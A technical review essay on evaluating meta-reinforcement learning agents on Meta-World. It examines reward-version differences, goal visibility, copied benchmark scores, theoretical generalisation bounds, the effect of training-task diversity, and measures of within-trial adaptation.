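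The percentage of violations contains information that a success rate discards. An agent that drives almost to the goal and then stops gets a better score than one that heads the wrong way from the start, and the first violation suggests where to look for the mistake. This information could help on hard tasks where every method has a success rate near zero.

But checking more states doesn't add tasks. The states on one path are closely related, so thousands of them in 6 tasks still amount to 6 observations of how well the agent handles new tasks. Violation rates may vary less between tasks than success rates do, in which case fewer tasks would be enough, but the experiments don't test this. They show only that violation rates agree with the number of solved tasks.

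Subramanian and colleagues prove that if a valid certificate exists for a set of demonstrations, those demonstrations reach their goals safely. This guarantee doesn't cover an agent's behaviour on unseen tasks. On those tasks, the network has to extrapolate to task numbers beyond its training range, so a violation may be an error of the certificate rather than the agent. An agent could also receive violations for a successful attempt if it took a different route from the planner's.

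Requiring steady progress is a particular problem for meta-RL, because an agent that doesn't know where the goal is has to search for it, and a good search often leads away from the goal. VariBAD's systematic exploration of a grid is close to the best possible strategy, yet it would break the rule that the certificate must fall at every step. Researchers could score only the episodes after adaptation, but then they wouldn't measure how well the agent explores.

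The method can't replace success rates on ML10 or ML45. It needs deterministic dynamics, demonstrations from a planner and a rule that turns each task into the next, and no such rule turns closing a door into pulling a lever. It is better suited to tests with parametric variation. In those tests, a generator or a list of goal positions can already supply as many test tasks as researchers want, so the method would mainly help them find out why an agent fails.

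## Why do published scores on the same test disagree?

MAML reaches 31.6% on the held-out families of ML10 in the revised Meta-World paper, but only 13.2% in the 2025 study *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*. Part of the gap comes from the choice of checkpoint, because the 31.6% is an average of the highest scores MAML reached and the 13.2% is a final score. Papers on ML10 and ML45 also differ in the rewards agents receive, the information they have about the goal, and the amount of training and practice they get.

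### The same test under different conditions

*Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (Shala, Biedenkapp and Grabocka, 2024) introduced HTrMRL, in which one transformer summarises a few time steps from each of the last 25 episodes and another combines the summaries. Other recent methods include ECET, from a team that includes the same three researchers; SDVT, which breaks tasks into subtasks; and AMAGO-2, which also uses a transformer.

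The table lists success rates (in per cent) on held-out families. V1 and V2 are Meta-World's older and newer reward functions. An empty cell means the source in that row doesn't clearly state the value for these tests.

| Method | Source | ML10 | ML45 | Rewards | Training steps | Seeds | Goal | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Yu and colleagues | 31.6 | 39.9 | V2 | | 10 | | 10 episodes (ML10), 20 episodes (ML45) |
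| RL² | Yu and colleagues | 35.8 | 33.3 | V2 | | 10 | | 10 episodes |
| MAML, RL² | McLean and colleagues | plotted only | plotted only | V1 and V2 | | 10 | hidden | 10 episodes |
| HTrMRL | Shala and colleagues | about 35 | about 40 | | 50 million | 5 | | |
| GLiBRL | You and Kurniawati | plotted only | plotted only | V2 | 20 million (ML10), 50 million (ML45) | 10 | | none |
| ECET, SDVT, AMAGO-2 | You and Kurniawati, from earlier results | plotted only | plotted only | V2 | | | | |
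| METTA | Najar and colleagues | over 50 | over 50 | | | 5 | visible | trial of 25 episodes |

Comparing scores across rows can be misleading. HTrMRL did better than RL², a much older method, when Shala and colleagues ran RL² themselves, but its 35% on ML10 looks no better than the 35.8% in the row for RL².

RL² also learned less in Shala and colleagues' experiments than in the original ones, although both teams used the garage library. Yu and colleagues report 86.9% for RL² on ML10's training families, while only HTrMRL got above 80% in Shala and colleagues' experiments. The difference could come from the length of training, the reward version, or the use of highest scores in the original results, but the two papers don't give enough detail to tell which.

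### Two sets of reward functions

Meta-World's V1 rewards were based on a single function for picking up and placing an object. It rewarded a fixed sequence of movements: move the gripper above the object, lower it, close it, lift the object, carry it to the goal and put it down. The rewards for other task families left out the unneeded steps. This worked reasonably well for some families, but on others an agent could maximise the reward and still rarely succeed.

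The V2 rewards replaced them in the 2021 revision. There are 50 functions, mostly written separately, and they contain fewer instructions about how to move. Each function scores conditions such as "the gripper holds the object" between 0 and 1. When two conditions with scores $a$ and $b$ must both hold, the function usually combines them with the Hamacher product:

$$H(a,b)=\frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

If the first condition is fully met, $a=1$ and $H(1,b)=b$, so the reward depends only on the condition the agent hasn't met yet. If both are half met, $H$ is 1/3. The designers multiplied the final value by 10, which gives every family the same maximum. In V1, by contrast, the reward for picking up and placing an object starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per time step.

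According to McLean and colleagues, the V2 rewards overwrote the V1 rewards in the software at some point without clear documentation. Two papers could therefore both report results on ML10 even though their agents learned from different rewards. The success rate doesn't include the reward, so it doesn't show which version the researchers used.

Meta-World's version numbers can confuse readers. Task names in the current software end in "v3", as in "reach-v3", but there are no V3 rewards. For example, You and Kurniawati used V2 rewards in the third version of Meta-World.

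### Why V1 hurt RL² but not MAML

To measure the effect of the rewards, McLean and colleagues trained MAML and RL² with both versions on ML10 and ML45, using ten seeds, and compared interquartile means on the held-out families. They found no statistical difference between MAML with V1, MAML with V2 and RL² with V2. RL² with V1 scored far lower, close to the RL² score in the original Meta-World paper. The rewards, rather than the method, therefore probably caused at least part of RL²'s weak performance in that paper.

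The three similar results aren't necessarily equal. If the standard error of each score is about 2 points, as in the earlier example with ten seeds on five fixed families, the standard error of a difference is about 3 points. A true difference of 5 points could then easily go undetected.

McLean and colleagues think RL² did badly with V1 because it receives the latest reward as an input, which they didn't rescale. The other inputs, such as the gripper's position, are small numbers. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies the reward by 0.1, adds the other inputs and applies tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. A V2 reward contributes at most 1 to the sum, and since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the other inputs can still change the output. A V1 reward of 1,200 contributes 120, so the output is practically 1, as it would be for a reward of 100, and moving the gripper has almost no effect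 on it.

Training could shrink the weight on the reward input, but rewards would then have little effect on the agent in families where they are much smaller. This explanation is plausible, but comparing V1 with V2 doesn't prove it, because they differ in more than reward scale. Running RL² on V1 with only the reward input rescaled would test it directly.

MAML's policy doesn't receive the reward as an input, and MAML uses rewards only to estimate advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. In these experiments, both methods calculated the expected return with a linear function refitted to each batch of experience. McLean and colleagues argue that this kept the advantages at a manageable size with either reward version.

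Multi-task methods were more sensitive because they train a neural network to predict returns, which is harder when the returns are very large and differ greatly between families. All the multi-task methods that McLean and colleagues tested did better with V2. PaCo's score, for example, rose from 26.2% to 73.6% on ten families.

Like RL², many newer meta-RL methods, including HTrMRL and METTA, receive past rewards as inputs, so a change of reward version could affect them too. Najar and colleagues rescale rewards when training METTA, which may reduce the effect. Neither their paper nor the HTrMRL paper states which reward version it used, so readers can't rule out that different versions account for part of the difference between their results.

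### Visible and hidden goals

Researchers also disagree about whether the agent should see the goal. McLean and colleagues write that in meta-RL the three goal coordinates are set to zero, which hides the goal from the agent. Najar and colleagues hide the goal in ML1 but show it in ML10 and ML45, and they describe this as the standard convention among the methods they compare with.

In the original paper, Yu and colleagues state that the agent doesn't see the goal in ML1. For ML10 and ML45, they state only that it gets no task label, so it's unclear whether the agent sees the goal in those tests. Shala and colleagues describe the tests the same way.

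When the goal is visible, an agent can infer much of its task from it and needs less information from the rewards. If the agent sees the positions of both the object and the goal, it can use one general rule, "move the object to the goal", in many task families. For instance, if the goal is 20 cm in front of a drawer's handle, the agent can infer that it should pull. It still has to work out how the object moves and whether to grasp it.

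When the goal is hidden, the agent has to infer from the rewards both what kind of task it faces and where the object should end up. Hiding the goal makes little difference when the object is a lever, but an agent that has to put an object on a shelf may have to search for the right place.

Najar and colleagues also define a trial differently for ML10 and ML45. All episodes in a trial belong to the same family, but the object and goal positions may change between episodes. In McLean and colleagues' procedure, the agent adapts to a position and is then scored on that same position. In METTA's trials, an agent can carry over what it learned about the family, but remembering the last goal's position may not help.

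Showing the goal makes sense if it keeps moving, but together these choices make ML10 a test of recognising and mastering a new family of tasks, without the search for a hidden goal. METTA's score of over 50% therefore can't show that it would beat a method that scored 35% with hidden goals.

Visible goals don't fully explain METTA's high score, though. Najar and colleagues also showed the goal to the methods they compared with METTA, and METTA still led by up to about 40 percentage points on the held-out families. Testing METTA with hidden goals that stay fixed for the whole trial would show how much its score depends on seeing the goals.

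### Unequal practice and training

The adaptation budgets range from none to a trial of 25 episodes. GLiBRL, by You and Kurniawati, is scored from the start. They call this "zero-shot", although GLiBRL updates its estimate of the task at every step during scoring. Najar and colleagues let the agent build up information over 25 episodes. Using information from earlier episodes matters a great deal for METTA, whose success rate on ML10's held-out families stayed around 30% without it.

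Scoring without practice could be especially unfair to MAML, whose starting weights need not perform well before the gradient step. The paper by You and Kurniawati describes its evaluation as involving no gradient updates. If that included MAML, they measured it before it had adapted.

Training budgets differ as well. HTrMRL trained for 50 million steps on ML10, two and a half times as many as GLiBRL. A longer budget can change the ranking of methods as well as their scores. In the original experiments on ML10, MAML did better than RL² on the held-out families early in training, but RL² overtook it later. MAML's early lead may help explain why it has a better average rank than RL² in the comparison by You and Kurniawati, which used 20 million steps and included early checkpoints.

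Giving every method the same number of steps makes a comparison fairer, but the choice of settings can still favor one method. Najar and colleagues gave all methods the same number of steps and ran the older ones with the default settings from each method's published code. Those settings may suit a longer training run. A new method can then score higher partly because its developers chose its settings for that number of steps.

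### Numbers copied from other papers

Researchers often copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers instead of running the methods again. The comparison then also reflects any differences in rewards, goals or budgets between the papers.

A multi-task example from McLean and colleagues shows how large the error can be. The paper that introduced a method called MOORE lists a success rate of 88.7% for it on ten families, compared with 71.8% for an older method, Soft Modularization. But MOORE had learned from V2 rewards and Soft Modularization from V1. McLean and colleagues ran both methods with both versions:

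| Method | Published | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

In the published scores, MOORE leads the older method by almost 17 points. When both use the same rewards, MOORE trails by 10 points on V1 and about 2 points on V2. The new reward functions had raised the older method's score by more than 13 points, so MOORE's apparent lead came mostly from the change in rewards.

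The results on 50 families are less clear because *Meta-World+*, though a careful rerun, reports two scores for MOORE with V2. The main comparison lists 65.3%, about level with Soft Modularization's 65.8%, but an appendix table lists 72.0%.

Copied scores also affect recent comparisons on ML10 and ML45. To evaluate GLiBRL, You and Kurniawati ran MAML, RL² and VariBAD themselves but copied the other methods' results from the ECET paper. They checked that the reward version was the same, which removes one major problem. Their description doesn't show whether the copied results also used the same goal visibility and adaptation budget. GLiBRL's lead over the three methods they ran is therefore more reliable than its lead over ECET or AMAGO-2.

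They also left PEARL out of the comparison, citing the 2021 Meta-World paper for a success rate below 3% on ML10 after 100 million steps. That paper's results table lists 13%. Both numbers could be right if one comes from a learning curve and the other averages the highest scores, but quoting either without saying how it was calculated would mislead readers.

Which method appears to win can depend on which sentence of the original paper a reader quotes. The text swaps the ML10 scores of MAML and RL². The caption of the results table also names MAML as the best method on ML10 and RL² as the best on ML45, but the numbers in the table show the reverse on both tests.

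The same name can also refer to different versions of a method. You and Kurniawati use "AMAGO" for the second version of that method, AMAGO-2, while Najar and colleagues use it for the first. MAML needs a reinforcement learning algorithm to update its weights, and the choice of algorithm varies. Yu and colleagues write that they trained it with PPO, whereas McLean and colleagues used an older, related algorithm called trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Shala and colleagues call their version "MAML PPO" in the text and "MAML TRPO" in their charts.

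### Where the best scores stand in late 2026

METTA has the highest results of those compared here, with more than 50% on the held-out families of both ML10 and ML45. Najar and colleagues published them in October 2026. GLiBRL has the highest overall success rate in its own comparison, but neither paper tests the other's method. GLiBRL had no practice before scoring, while METTA had trials of 25 episodes, so their scores don't show which method is better.

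Comparisons are most reliable between methods that the same researchers ran under the same conditions. McLean and colleagues' results support the conclusion that MAML and RL² perform similarly on these families when both learn from V2 rewards. Shala and colleagues' results support the conclusion that HTrMRL outperforms the older methods after 50 million steps.

METTA's lead over the methods that Najar and colleagues ran is good evidence that it outperforms them when the agent can see the goal. The lead is probably too large to be explained entirely by the settings chosen for the older methods. Real progress since 2021 is therefore likely, but subtracting 35.8% from METTA's score wouldn't measure it, because the conditions changed along with the methods.

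Error bars also measure different things in different papers, so a narrow band in one may represent more uncertainty than a wider band in another. The HTrMRL and METTA charts show one standard error on each side of the mean over five seeds. A 95% interval from the same seeds would be 2.78 times as wide. McLean and colleagues plot 95% intervals, as do You and Kurniawati.

### Explicit versions, reruns and their cost

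McLean and colleagues recommend that researchers state which version of a benchmark they used and run older methods themselves instead of copying published scores. Their software lets users choose between V1 and V2, so researchers can reproduce older results and make new comparisons using the same rewards.

A paper can state the version of the test in one sentence, along with whether the goal is visible, the adaptation budget, the number of training steps and the choice of checkpoint. These details wouldn't make old scores comparable, but they would let readers identify which scores can be compared.

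Reruns are expensive. On one high-end graphics processor, McLean and colleagues needed about 6 hours for a multi-task run on 10 families and 25 hours for one on 50. If runs on ML10 and ML45 take about as long, rerunning seven older methods with ten seeds on both tests would take

$$7\times10\times(6+25)=2{,}170\text{ hours,}$$

or about 90 days on one processor. Eight processors would finish in about 11 days, which is feasible for a well-equipped laboratory but a serious obstacle for a small one. Some methods would take longer. Najar and colleagues measured 105 milliseconds per step for ECET when it used 500 steps from each of 25 episodes, compared with about 2 milliseconds for METTA's memory.

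Getting the code to run also takes work. The official VariBAD code doesn't support Meta-World, so You and Kurniawati had to write their own version, and they describe ECET as not open-source. Researchers with limited resources could rerun only the strongest two or three methods and list scores copied from other papers separately, with the conditions under which they were measured.

A rerun can also underestimate an older method if the new code contains a mistake or uses poor settings. Researchers can check for this by first trying to reproduce the published score under the original conditions. McLean and colleagues did so for four multi-task methods on ten families and came within six points for three of them. For the fourth, PCGrad, they got 70.5% instead of the published 90%. They suspect that its developers used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available. If so, more computing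 time would not reproduce the score.

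## Do more, and more varied, training tasks improve results on unseen ones?

Training on more tasks should make it harder for an agent to succeed by memorising solutions and easier for it to learn what the tasks have in common. Experiments support this for new variations of task families seen in training. The evidence is weaker for new families, mainly because the usual comparison, ML10 against ML45, changes the test families as well as the training families.

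### What the generalisation gap measures

A wide generalisation gap between training and held-out scores can be a sign of meta-overfitting, where meta-training makes an agent good at learning its training tasks but not other tasks from the same distribution.

A small gap between success rates on training tasks and new tasks doesn't show good transfer. An agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts on training tasks and 88% on new ones has the same gap as an agent that succeeds in 12% and 10%, but the second agent has learned little that it could transfer. MAML falls between these cases on ML45, where its gap is small and both scores are near 40%.

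The method with the smallest gap can even be the worst one. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods that learn from recorded data instead of practising in the training tasks. On ML10, the method with the smallest gap (22.9 points) had the lowest success rate on held-out families (2.5%), while the method with the largest gap (68.5 points) had the highest (15.0%).

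Part of a gap between training and test success can come from harder test tasks. Nakhaei and colleagues also trained agents on each Meta-World family separately and tested them at new positions. Their best method averaged 56% on the five families that ML10 holds out, compared with 83.5% on ML10's training families. The five held-out families therefore seem harder even for agents trained on them, which could explain about 27 points of the 68.5-point gap. The remaining 41 points are the difference between training on a family and never having trained on it. This split is rough, because learning one family at a time may be easier than learning ten together.

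Hoppmann and Scholz define another measure, the meta-generalisation error. It uses losses, so lower is better. For each task, they take the adapted agent's loss on fresh data and subtract its loss on the data it adapted to. If $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_{\text{train}}$ are the averages of this difference over held-out and training tasks, the error is

$$g_{\text{test}}-g_{\text{train}}$$

Hoppmann and Scholz sum the losses instead of averaging them, and point out that the losses need normalising because tasks can have different scales. On ML45, the sums would also have to account for the unequal numbers of task families, with 45 for training and only five held out.

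The meta-generalisation error can be zero for an agent that does badly on new tasks. Suppose its average loss in the training tasks is 0.10 on adaptation data and 0.15 on fresh data, while in the held-out tasks it is 0.60 on adaptation data and 0.65 on fresh data. Both differences are 0.05, so the error is zero, although the loss on fresh data is more than four times as high in the held-out tasks. The measure shows whether adaptation is equally reliable on training and held-out tasks, so researchers still need to report the scores as well.

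Normalisation is also a particular problem in reinforcement learning. Hoppmann and Scholz argue that rescaling rewards doesn't make different reward functions comparable, because the functions may encode quite different objectives.

### What theory can guarantee

Theorists compare an agent with the best possible one, which knows how likely each task is but not which task it faces. The agent's regret is the best agent's expected total reward on a new task minus the agent's own. A generalisation bound limits this regret with a stated probability.

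Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, assume that the $N$ training tasks and the test task are independent draws from one distribution. They also assume finitely many states, actions and costs, and an agent that follows the policy with the lowest average cost over the training tasks. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

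$$\text{regret}\le C\,T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $C$ is the largest possible cost per step and $K$ is the number of possible policies. Four times as many training tasks halve the limit.

The difficulty is that $K$ is very large, because a policy has to choose an action for every possible history. Even with only two states, two actions, two costs and ten steps, there are roughly $8^{10}$ histories, about a billion. In that case the limit guarantees nothing unless there are more than about 1.5 billion training tasks, because with fewer it is no lower than $CT$, the highest regret possible.

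A better proof can't avoid this in general. Tamar and colleagues construct a problem with $2^T$ tasks, each with its own binary code, which the agent sees before it makes a final choice. Even $2^T$ training tasks aren't enough to guarantee good results. If all the tasks are equally likely, about 37% of them are missing from a sample of that size, and the agent has no basis for choosing when it sees one of their codes.

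A better guarantee needs extra assumptions or a different training method. Tamar and colleagues add a penalty that stops any single training task from changing the policy much. When the set of possible tasks is finite, this removes the exponential growth with $T$, but the bound then depends on how often the rarest task occurs.

Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, use the training tasks to estimate the task distribution. If a task is a point in a space of $d$ parameters, such as speed or goal position, they place a small bump of probability on each training task and add up the bumps. The agent then trains on tasks from this smoothed distribution. For $n$ training tasks, the bound on its regret is proportional to

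$$\left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^{\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$$

where $\alpha$, at most 1, describes how smooth the true distribution is. With $\alpha=1$, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes $2^{d+2}$ times as many tasks. That is 8 times as many for a single parameter, 32 for three and 4,096 for ten. Varied tasks are therefore harder to cover, though Rimon and colleagues show that tasks with many parameters need fewer samples if most of the variation lies along a few directions.

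For test tasks from a different distribution, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* bounds the expected gap in return. With rewards between 0 and 1, its result is

$$\text{gap}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{2D}+\sqrt{\frac{2I_\theta}{n}}+\sqrt{2\bar I_\phi}\right)$$

The first term contains $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and test distributions, which is zero if they are the same. In the second term, $I_\theta$ is the information that the meta-parameters contain about the particular training tasks. This term shrinks as $n$ grows, if $I_\theta$ grows more slowly than $n$. In the third term, $\bar I_\phi$ is the average information that an adapted policy contains about its own task. It stays above zero even with unlimited training tasks, because a policy that adapts must depend on the task.

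More training tasks can't reduce the mismatch term, and even a modest mismatch makes the bound useless. The highest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound no longer constrains the return once the bracket reaches 1. A divergence of $D=0.5$ brings the bracket to 1 by itself. Two normal distributions with the same spread have that divergence when their means are one standard deviation apart.

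ML10's training and test distributions have no task families in common, which makes $D$ infinite. The paper also analyses agents that train on a broad set of tasks and are tested on only some of them. In that setting, adding training tasks that have little to do with the test tasks can make the bound worse. But this result applies only when the test tasks are of kinds the agent trained on, so it doesn't cover ML10 either.

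Other problems keep the earlier bounds from giving a usable number for ML10. People picked its task families by hand, so the families aren't independent draws from a distribution. Meta-World's states are continuous, while Tamar and colleagues' bounds require a finite number of states. Rimon and colleagues' bounds allow continuous states but require parameters that describe how tasks differ, which rules out non-parametric variation. Theory still predicts, qualitatively, that extra tasks help most when they fill in the region the test tasks come from.

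### More tasks within one family

Rimon and colleagues tested this prediction on a simple problem in which an agent must find a hidden goal on a half circle. They trained VariBAD on a fixed set of 10, 20, 30 or 40 goals and tested it on 50 others. The original VariBAD experiments drew new tasks throughout training, so the number of training tasks was effectively unlimited.

VariBAD failed to generalise when trained on 10 goals but was close to optimal when trained on 40. The test tasks came from the same distribution each time and only the number of training tasks changed, so this is good evidence that more training tasks help within a task family. It also suggests that the benefit levels off, since an agent already near the optimum has little to gain from more goals.

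Ten goals on a half circle are about 18 degrees apart on average, and 40 are about 4.5 degrees apart. An even grid with 40 values of each parameter would take 1,600 tasks for two parameters and 64,000 for three.

Rimon and colleagues also let the agent practise on imagined tasks drawn from their smoothed distribution. This raised its return with 20 and 30 training goals but didn't help with 10 or 40. Mixing the learned descriptions of real tasks to make new ones worked less well. They suggest this may be because the goals lie on a half circle, so a point between two of them falls inside it, and mixing produces tasks that can't appear in the test.

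The spread of the training tasks can matter as well as their number. Nakhaei and colleagues trained on 20 tasks for each of several simulated robots. In three tests, the new speeds fell in gaps between the trained ranges, and their best method's average return was at most 2% lower than on new tasks within those ranges. In three others, body length and speed went beyond the trained ranges, and the return was 7% to 16% lower. The two groups of tests used different robots and tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results fit the prediction that coverage matters.

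Task generators make much larger training sets possible. Tamar and colleagues cite the procedurally generated environments of Cobbe and colleagues as an example of increasing the number of training tasks to improve generalisation. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent is a later large-scale agent that Hoppmann and Scholz call the current state of the art in meta-RL. It combines a transformer with distillation, where one network learns from another, and an automated curriculum that selects training tasks, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of the number or variety of tasks alone. To measure that effect, researchers have to change the tasks and keep the rest of the method the same.

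### Why ML10 and ML45 can't settle the question

Nakhaei and colleagues conclude from their ML10 and ML45 results that more diverse training environments improve test performance. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over six runs. All six methods turn experience into a vector that describes the task and differ mainly in how they train the network that produces it.

| Method | ML10 training | ML10 held-out | ML45 training | ML45 held-out | Change in held-out score |
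|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO | 43.3 | 3.3 | 32.8 | 8.3 | +5.0 |
| FOCAL | 43.3 | 5.0 | 32.2 | 3.3 | −1.7 |
| UNICORN-SUP | 25.4 | 2.5 | 30.7 | 18.3 | +15.8 |
| UNICORN-SS | 43.3 | 4.2 | 35.9 | 18.3 | +14.1 |
| Autoregression | 44.4 | 5.5 | 42.4 | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| Temporal consistency | 83.5 | 15.0 | 58.7 | 24.0 | +9.0 |

The held-out score is higher on ML45 for four methods and slightly lower for two. Judging by the published 95% intervals, only the two UNICORN methods and temporal consistency improve by clearly more than the variation between runs. With only five test families, even the largest increases could come from progress on a single family.

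The gap between scores on the training and held-out families is a poor measure of generalisation here too. For temporal consistency, it falls from 68.5 points on ML10 to 34.7 on ML45, but almost three quarters of that fall comes from a lower score on the training families.

The larger problem is the change of test families. Let $S(A,B)$ be the success rate of an agent that trains on the families in $A$ and is tested on those in $B$. If $A_{10}$ and $A_{45}$ are the two training sets and $B_{10}$ and $B_{45}$ the two test sets, the published difference is

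$$S(A_{45},B_{45})-S(A_{10},B_{10})=\big[S(A_{45},B_{45})-S(A_{10},B_{45})\big]+\big[S(A_{10},B_{45})-S(A_{10},B_{10})\big]$$

The difference between published ML10 and ML45 scores is the effect of the additional training families plus the difference between an ML10-trained agent's scores on the two tests. The published scores don't show how large each part is.

In the original study, MAML's held-out score was 8.3 points higher on ML45 than on ML10. The two benchmarks have different test families, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of training on more families. The additional training families raised the score by about 15 points if the ML10 agent would have scored 25% on ML45's test families, but lowered it by about 5 points if that agent would have scored 45%.

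In the single-family experiments by Nakhaei and colleagues, all six methods did worse on average on the five families that ML45 holds out than on the five that ML10 holds out. Temporal consistency, for example, averaged 47% on ML45's families and 56% on ML10's. This makes it less likely that ML45 scores are higher simply because its test is easier. But a family that is hard to learn from its own data may still be easy to learn after training on related families. Practice with other doors and with faucets might help a great deal with door locks. The recorded data also limited the single-family scores, because the data for some families may contain no successful attempts.

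Researchers could measure the missing quantity, $S(A_{10},B_{45})$, by testing their existing ML10 agents on ML45's five test families, none of which is in ML10's training set. ML45's training set contains all ten of ML10's training families, so the comparison would isolate the effect of adding 35 more.

Even then, the number of families wouldn't be the only difference. Nakhaei and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes for every task, so more tasks also meant more data. When agents learn by practising, more families can mean less practice on each, which could make results worse. For example, the training budgets used by You and Kurniawati come to 2 million steps per family on ML10 but only 1.1 million on ML45.

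### ML25 and the flat MAML scores

McLean and colleagues chose the training families for ML25, their intermediate-sized test, using an agent they had trained on all 50 families. They picked 12 families that the agent solved and 13 that it didn't. In their multi-task experiments, a run on 25 families took about 12 hours.

MAML performed almost the same regardless of the size of the task set. Additional families may not help MAML, but the designers also chose the families in each training set differently. ML10's families resemble its test families, ML25 mixes easy and hard ones, and ML45 contains every family outside its test set. Less relevant families or a harder test could hide a benefit from adding more families.

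The network may also have been too small to benefit from more families. A multi-task agent in the same study got worse as the number of families grew, which McLean and colleagues attribute to limited network capacity. That explanation may not apply to MAML, which learns differently, but it is a reason to try larger networks before concluding that more families don't help.

### A controlled comparison

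A better experiment would keep the test families fixed while the training set grows. Researchers could again rotate the held-out families, this time in five random groups of ten. For each group, they would draw training sets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 families from the other 40, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. Two draws per group would give ten runs at each size, or 40 in total.

The researchers would then compare scores on the same test family before and after adding training families. Suppose the effect of going from 10 to 40 training families varies between test families with a standard deviation of 12 points. Ignoring variation between runs, testing on one group of ten families would give the average effect to within about ±8.6 points, and testing on all 50 would narrow that to ±3.4.

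The experiment would take about 375 hours, or 16 days on one processor, if each training family takes roughly half an hour of computing, as in McLean and colleagues' multi-task runs. This assumes that the training budget grows with the number of families, so each gets the same amount of practice. Repeating the runs on 40 families with the total training budget used for the smallest set would show whether variety still helps when practice is limited. A few runs with a larger network would test the capacity explanation.

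To separate the effect of variety from that of the number of tasks, the researchers could train one agent on 10 families with 40 positions each and another on 40 families with 10 positions each, giving both 400 training tasks. If the second agent did better on new families, the greater variety would be the likely reason.

The same runs could also show whether related families account for most of the benefit. For example, when door-close is in the test set, door-open will be among the first 5 training families in some draws and will be added only when the set grows to 40 in others. If the score on door-close jumps whenever door-open is added and hardly changes otherwise, adding one related family helps more than adding many unrelated ones.

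## Does a high success rate show that the agent adapted?

A high success rate on a held-out family does not by itself show that the agent adapted, because the agent may have succeeded without changing its behaviour in response to experience in the new task. For example, an agent that has practised sweeping a puck off a table may sweep one into a hole at its first attempt because the movements are so similar. To find out whether an agent adapted, researchers have to look at how its success changes over a trial and at what happens when they remove its experience of the new task.

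### Three agents with the same score

Suppose three agents each get four practice episodes on a held-out task, and only the fifth episode counts. All three score 60%, but their success rates over the whole trial differ (in per cent, averaged over tasks):

| Agent | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 (scored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never improves | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
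| Improves | 10 | 30 | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Gets worse | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 |

The agent that never improves may have no working memory at all. The one that gets worse started with a good policy that practice damaged. A few unlucky episodes could cause this by leading to a bad gradient step, or a trial could last longer than the memory can handle. On Meta-World, for example, Najar and colleagues trained their agent, METTA, on trials of 5 episodes and tested it on trials of 25.

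Scoring every episode doesn't solve the problem. An agent whose success rate goes from 10% to 50, 70, 80 and 90% also averages 60%.

Three measures describe the curve. Let $S_k$ be the success rate in episode $k$ of a trial with $H$ episodes, and let $S^*$ be the success rate of an agent that is told the task at the start. First-episode success is $S_1$, and the other two measures are

$$\text{gain}=S_H-S_1,\qquad \text{regret}=\sum_{k=1}^{H}\left(S^*-S_k\right)$$

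This regret is stricter than the regret in the theoretical bounds, which compare the agent with another that also doesn't know its task. Hoppmann and Scholz observe that papers often present performance measures only informally, in figures or captions, and that without precise measures it is hard to tell whether an ability is genuine meta-learning.

The gain is 0 points for the agent that never improves, +50 for the one that improves and −20 for the one that gets worse. If an agent that knows the task succeeds 90% of the time, their regrets are 1.5, 2.5 and 1.0 successes per trial, respectively. The agent that gets worse has the lowest regret because it starts so well. Regret measures the total successes lost by not knowing the task, so a low value is not evidence of adaptation.

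The gain must also be measured from a fair starting point. In Meta-World's procedure, agents may explore at random during practice but should act deterministically when scored, so an agent that learned nothing could score higher just because it stopped moving randomly. Researchers can avoid this by running the unadapted agent deterministically to measure $S_1$. For MAML, the curve has only two points under the default settings, because all ten practice episodes use the starting weights.

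### Adaptation within the first episode

An agent whose returns stay flat across episodes may still have adapted within the first one. On HalfCheetahVel, METTA earned high returns in its first episode and stayed at that level in later ones. The target speed is hidden, so METTA probably adapted to it early in the first episode, which lasts 100 steps.

Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2021) report an even more extreme case in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*. They introduced HyperX, a version of VariBAD that earns extra reward for exploring during meta-training, and tested both methods on new positions in three ML1 families. The table shows success rates in per cent. The first three rows come from the original Meta-World paper.

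| Method | Scored episode | Reach | Push | Pick-place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 10 | 48 | 74 | 12 |
| PEARL | 10 | 38 | 71 | 28 |
| RL² | 10 | 45 | 87 | 24 |
| VariBAD | 1 | 100 | 100 | 29 |
| HyperX | 1 | 100 | 100 | 43 |

VariBAD and HyperX had the same success rates in their second episode as in their first, so their gain was zero. They may still have adapted within the first episode. ML1 hides the goal, but the reward rises as the arm or puck gets closer to it, so the agents could have used the reward to find it.

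Because success at any moment counts, an arm could succeed by following the same search path on every task until it happened to pass the goal. Zintgraf and colleagues also trained both methods with a reward that signals only success, and both still reached 100% on reach and push. With that reward, the agent can learn only where the goal isn't until it first succeeds, and a fixed search path could do just as well up to that point. The agents could therefore have achieved a perfect score without inferring anything from rewards, although they may have done so.

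Counting steps would help here, because an agent that remembers the goal should reach it faster in the second episode even if its success rate can't rise. Duan and colleagues' maze agent got faster in its second episode while its success rate barely changed. The same caution applies to You and Kurniawati's "zero-shot" scores, because they include whatever the agent learns during the scored episode.

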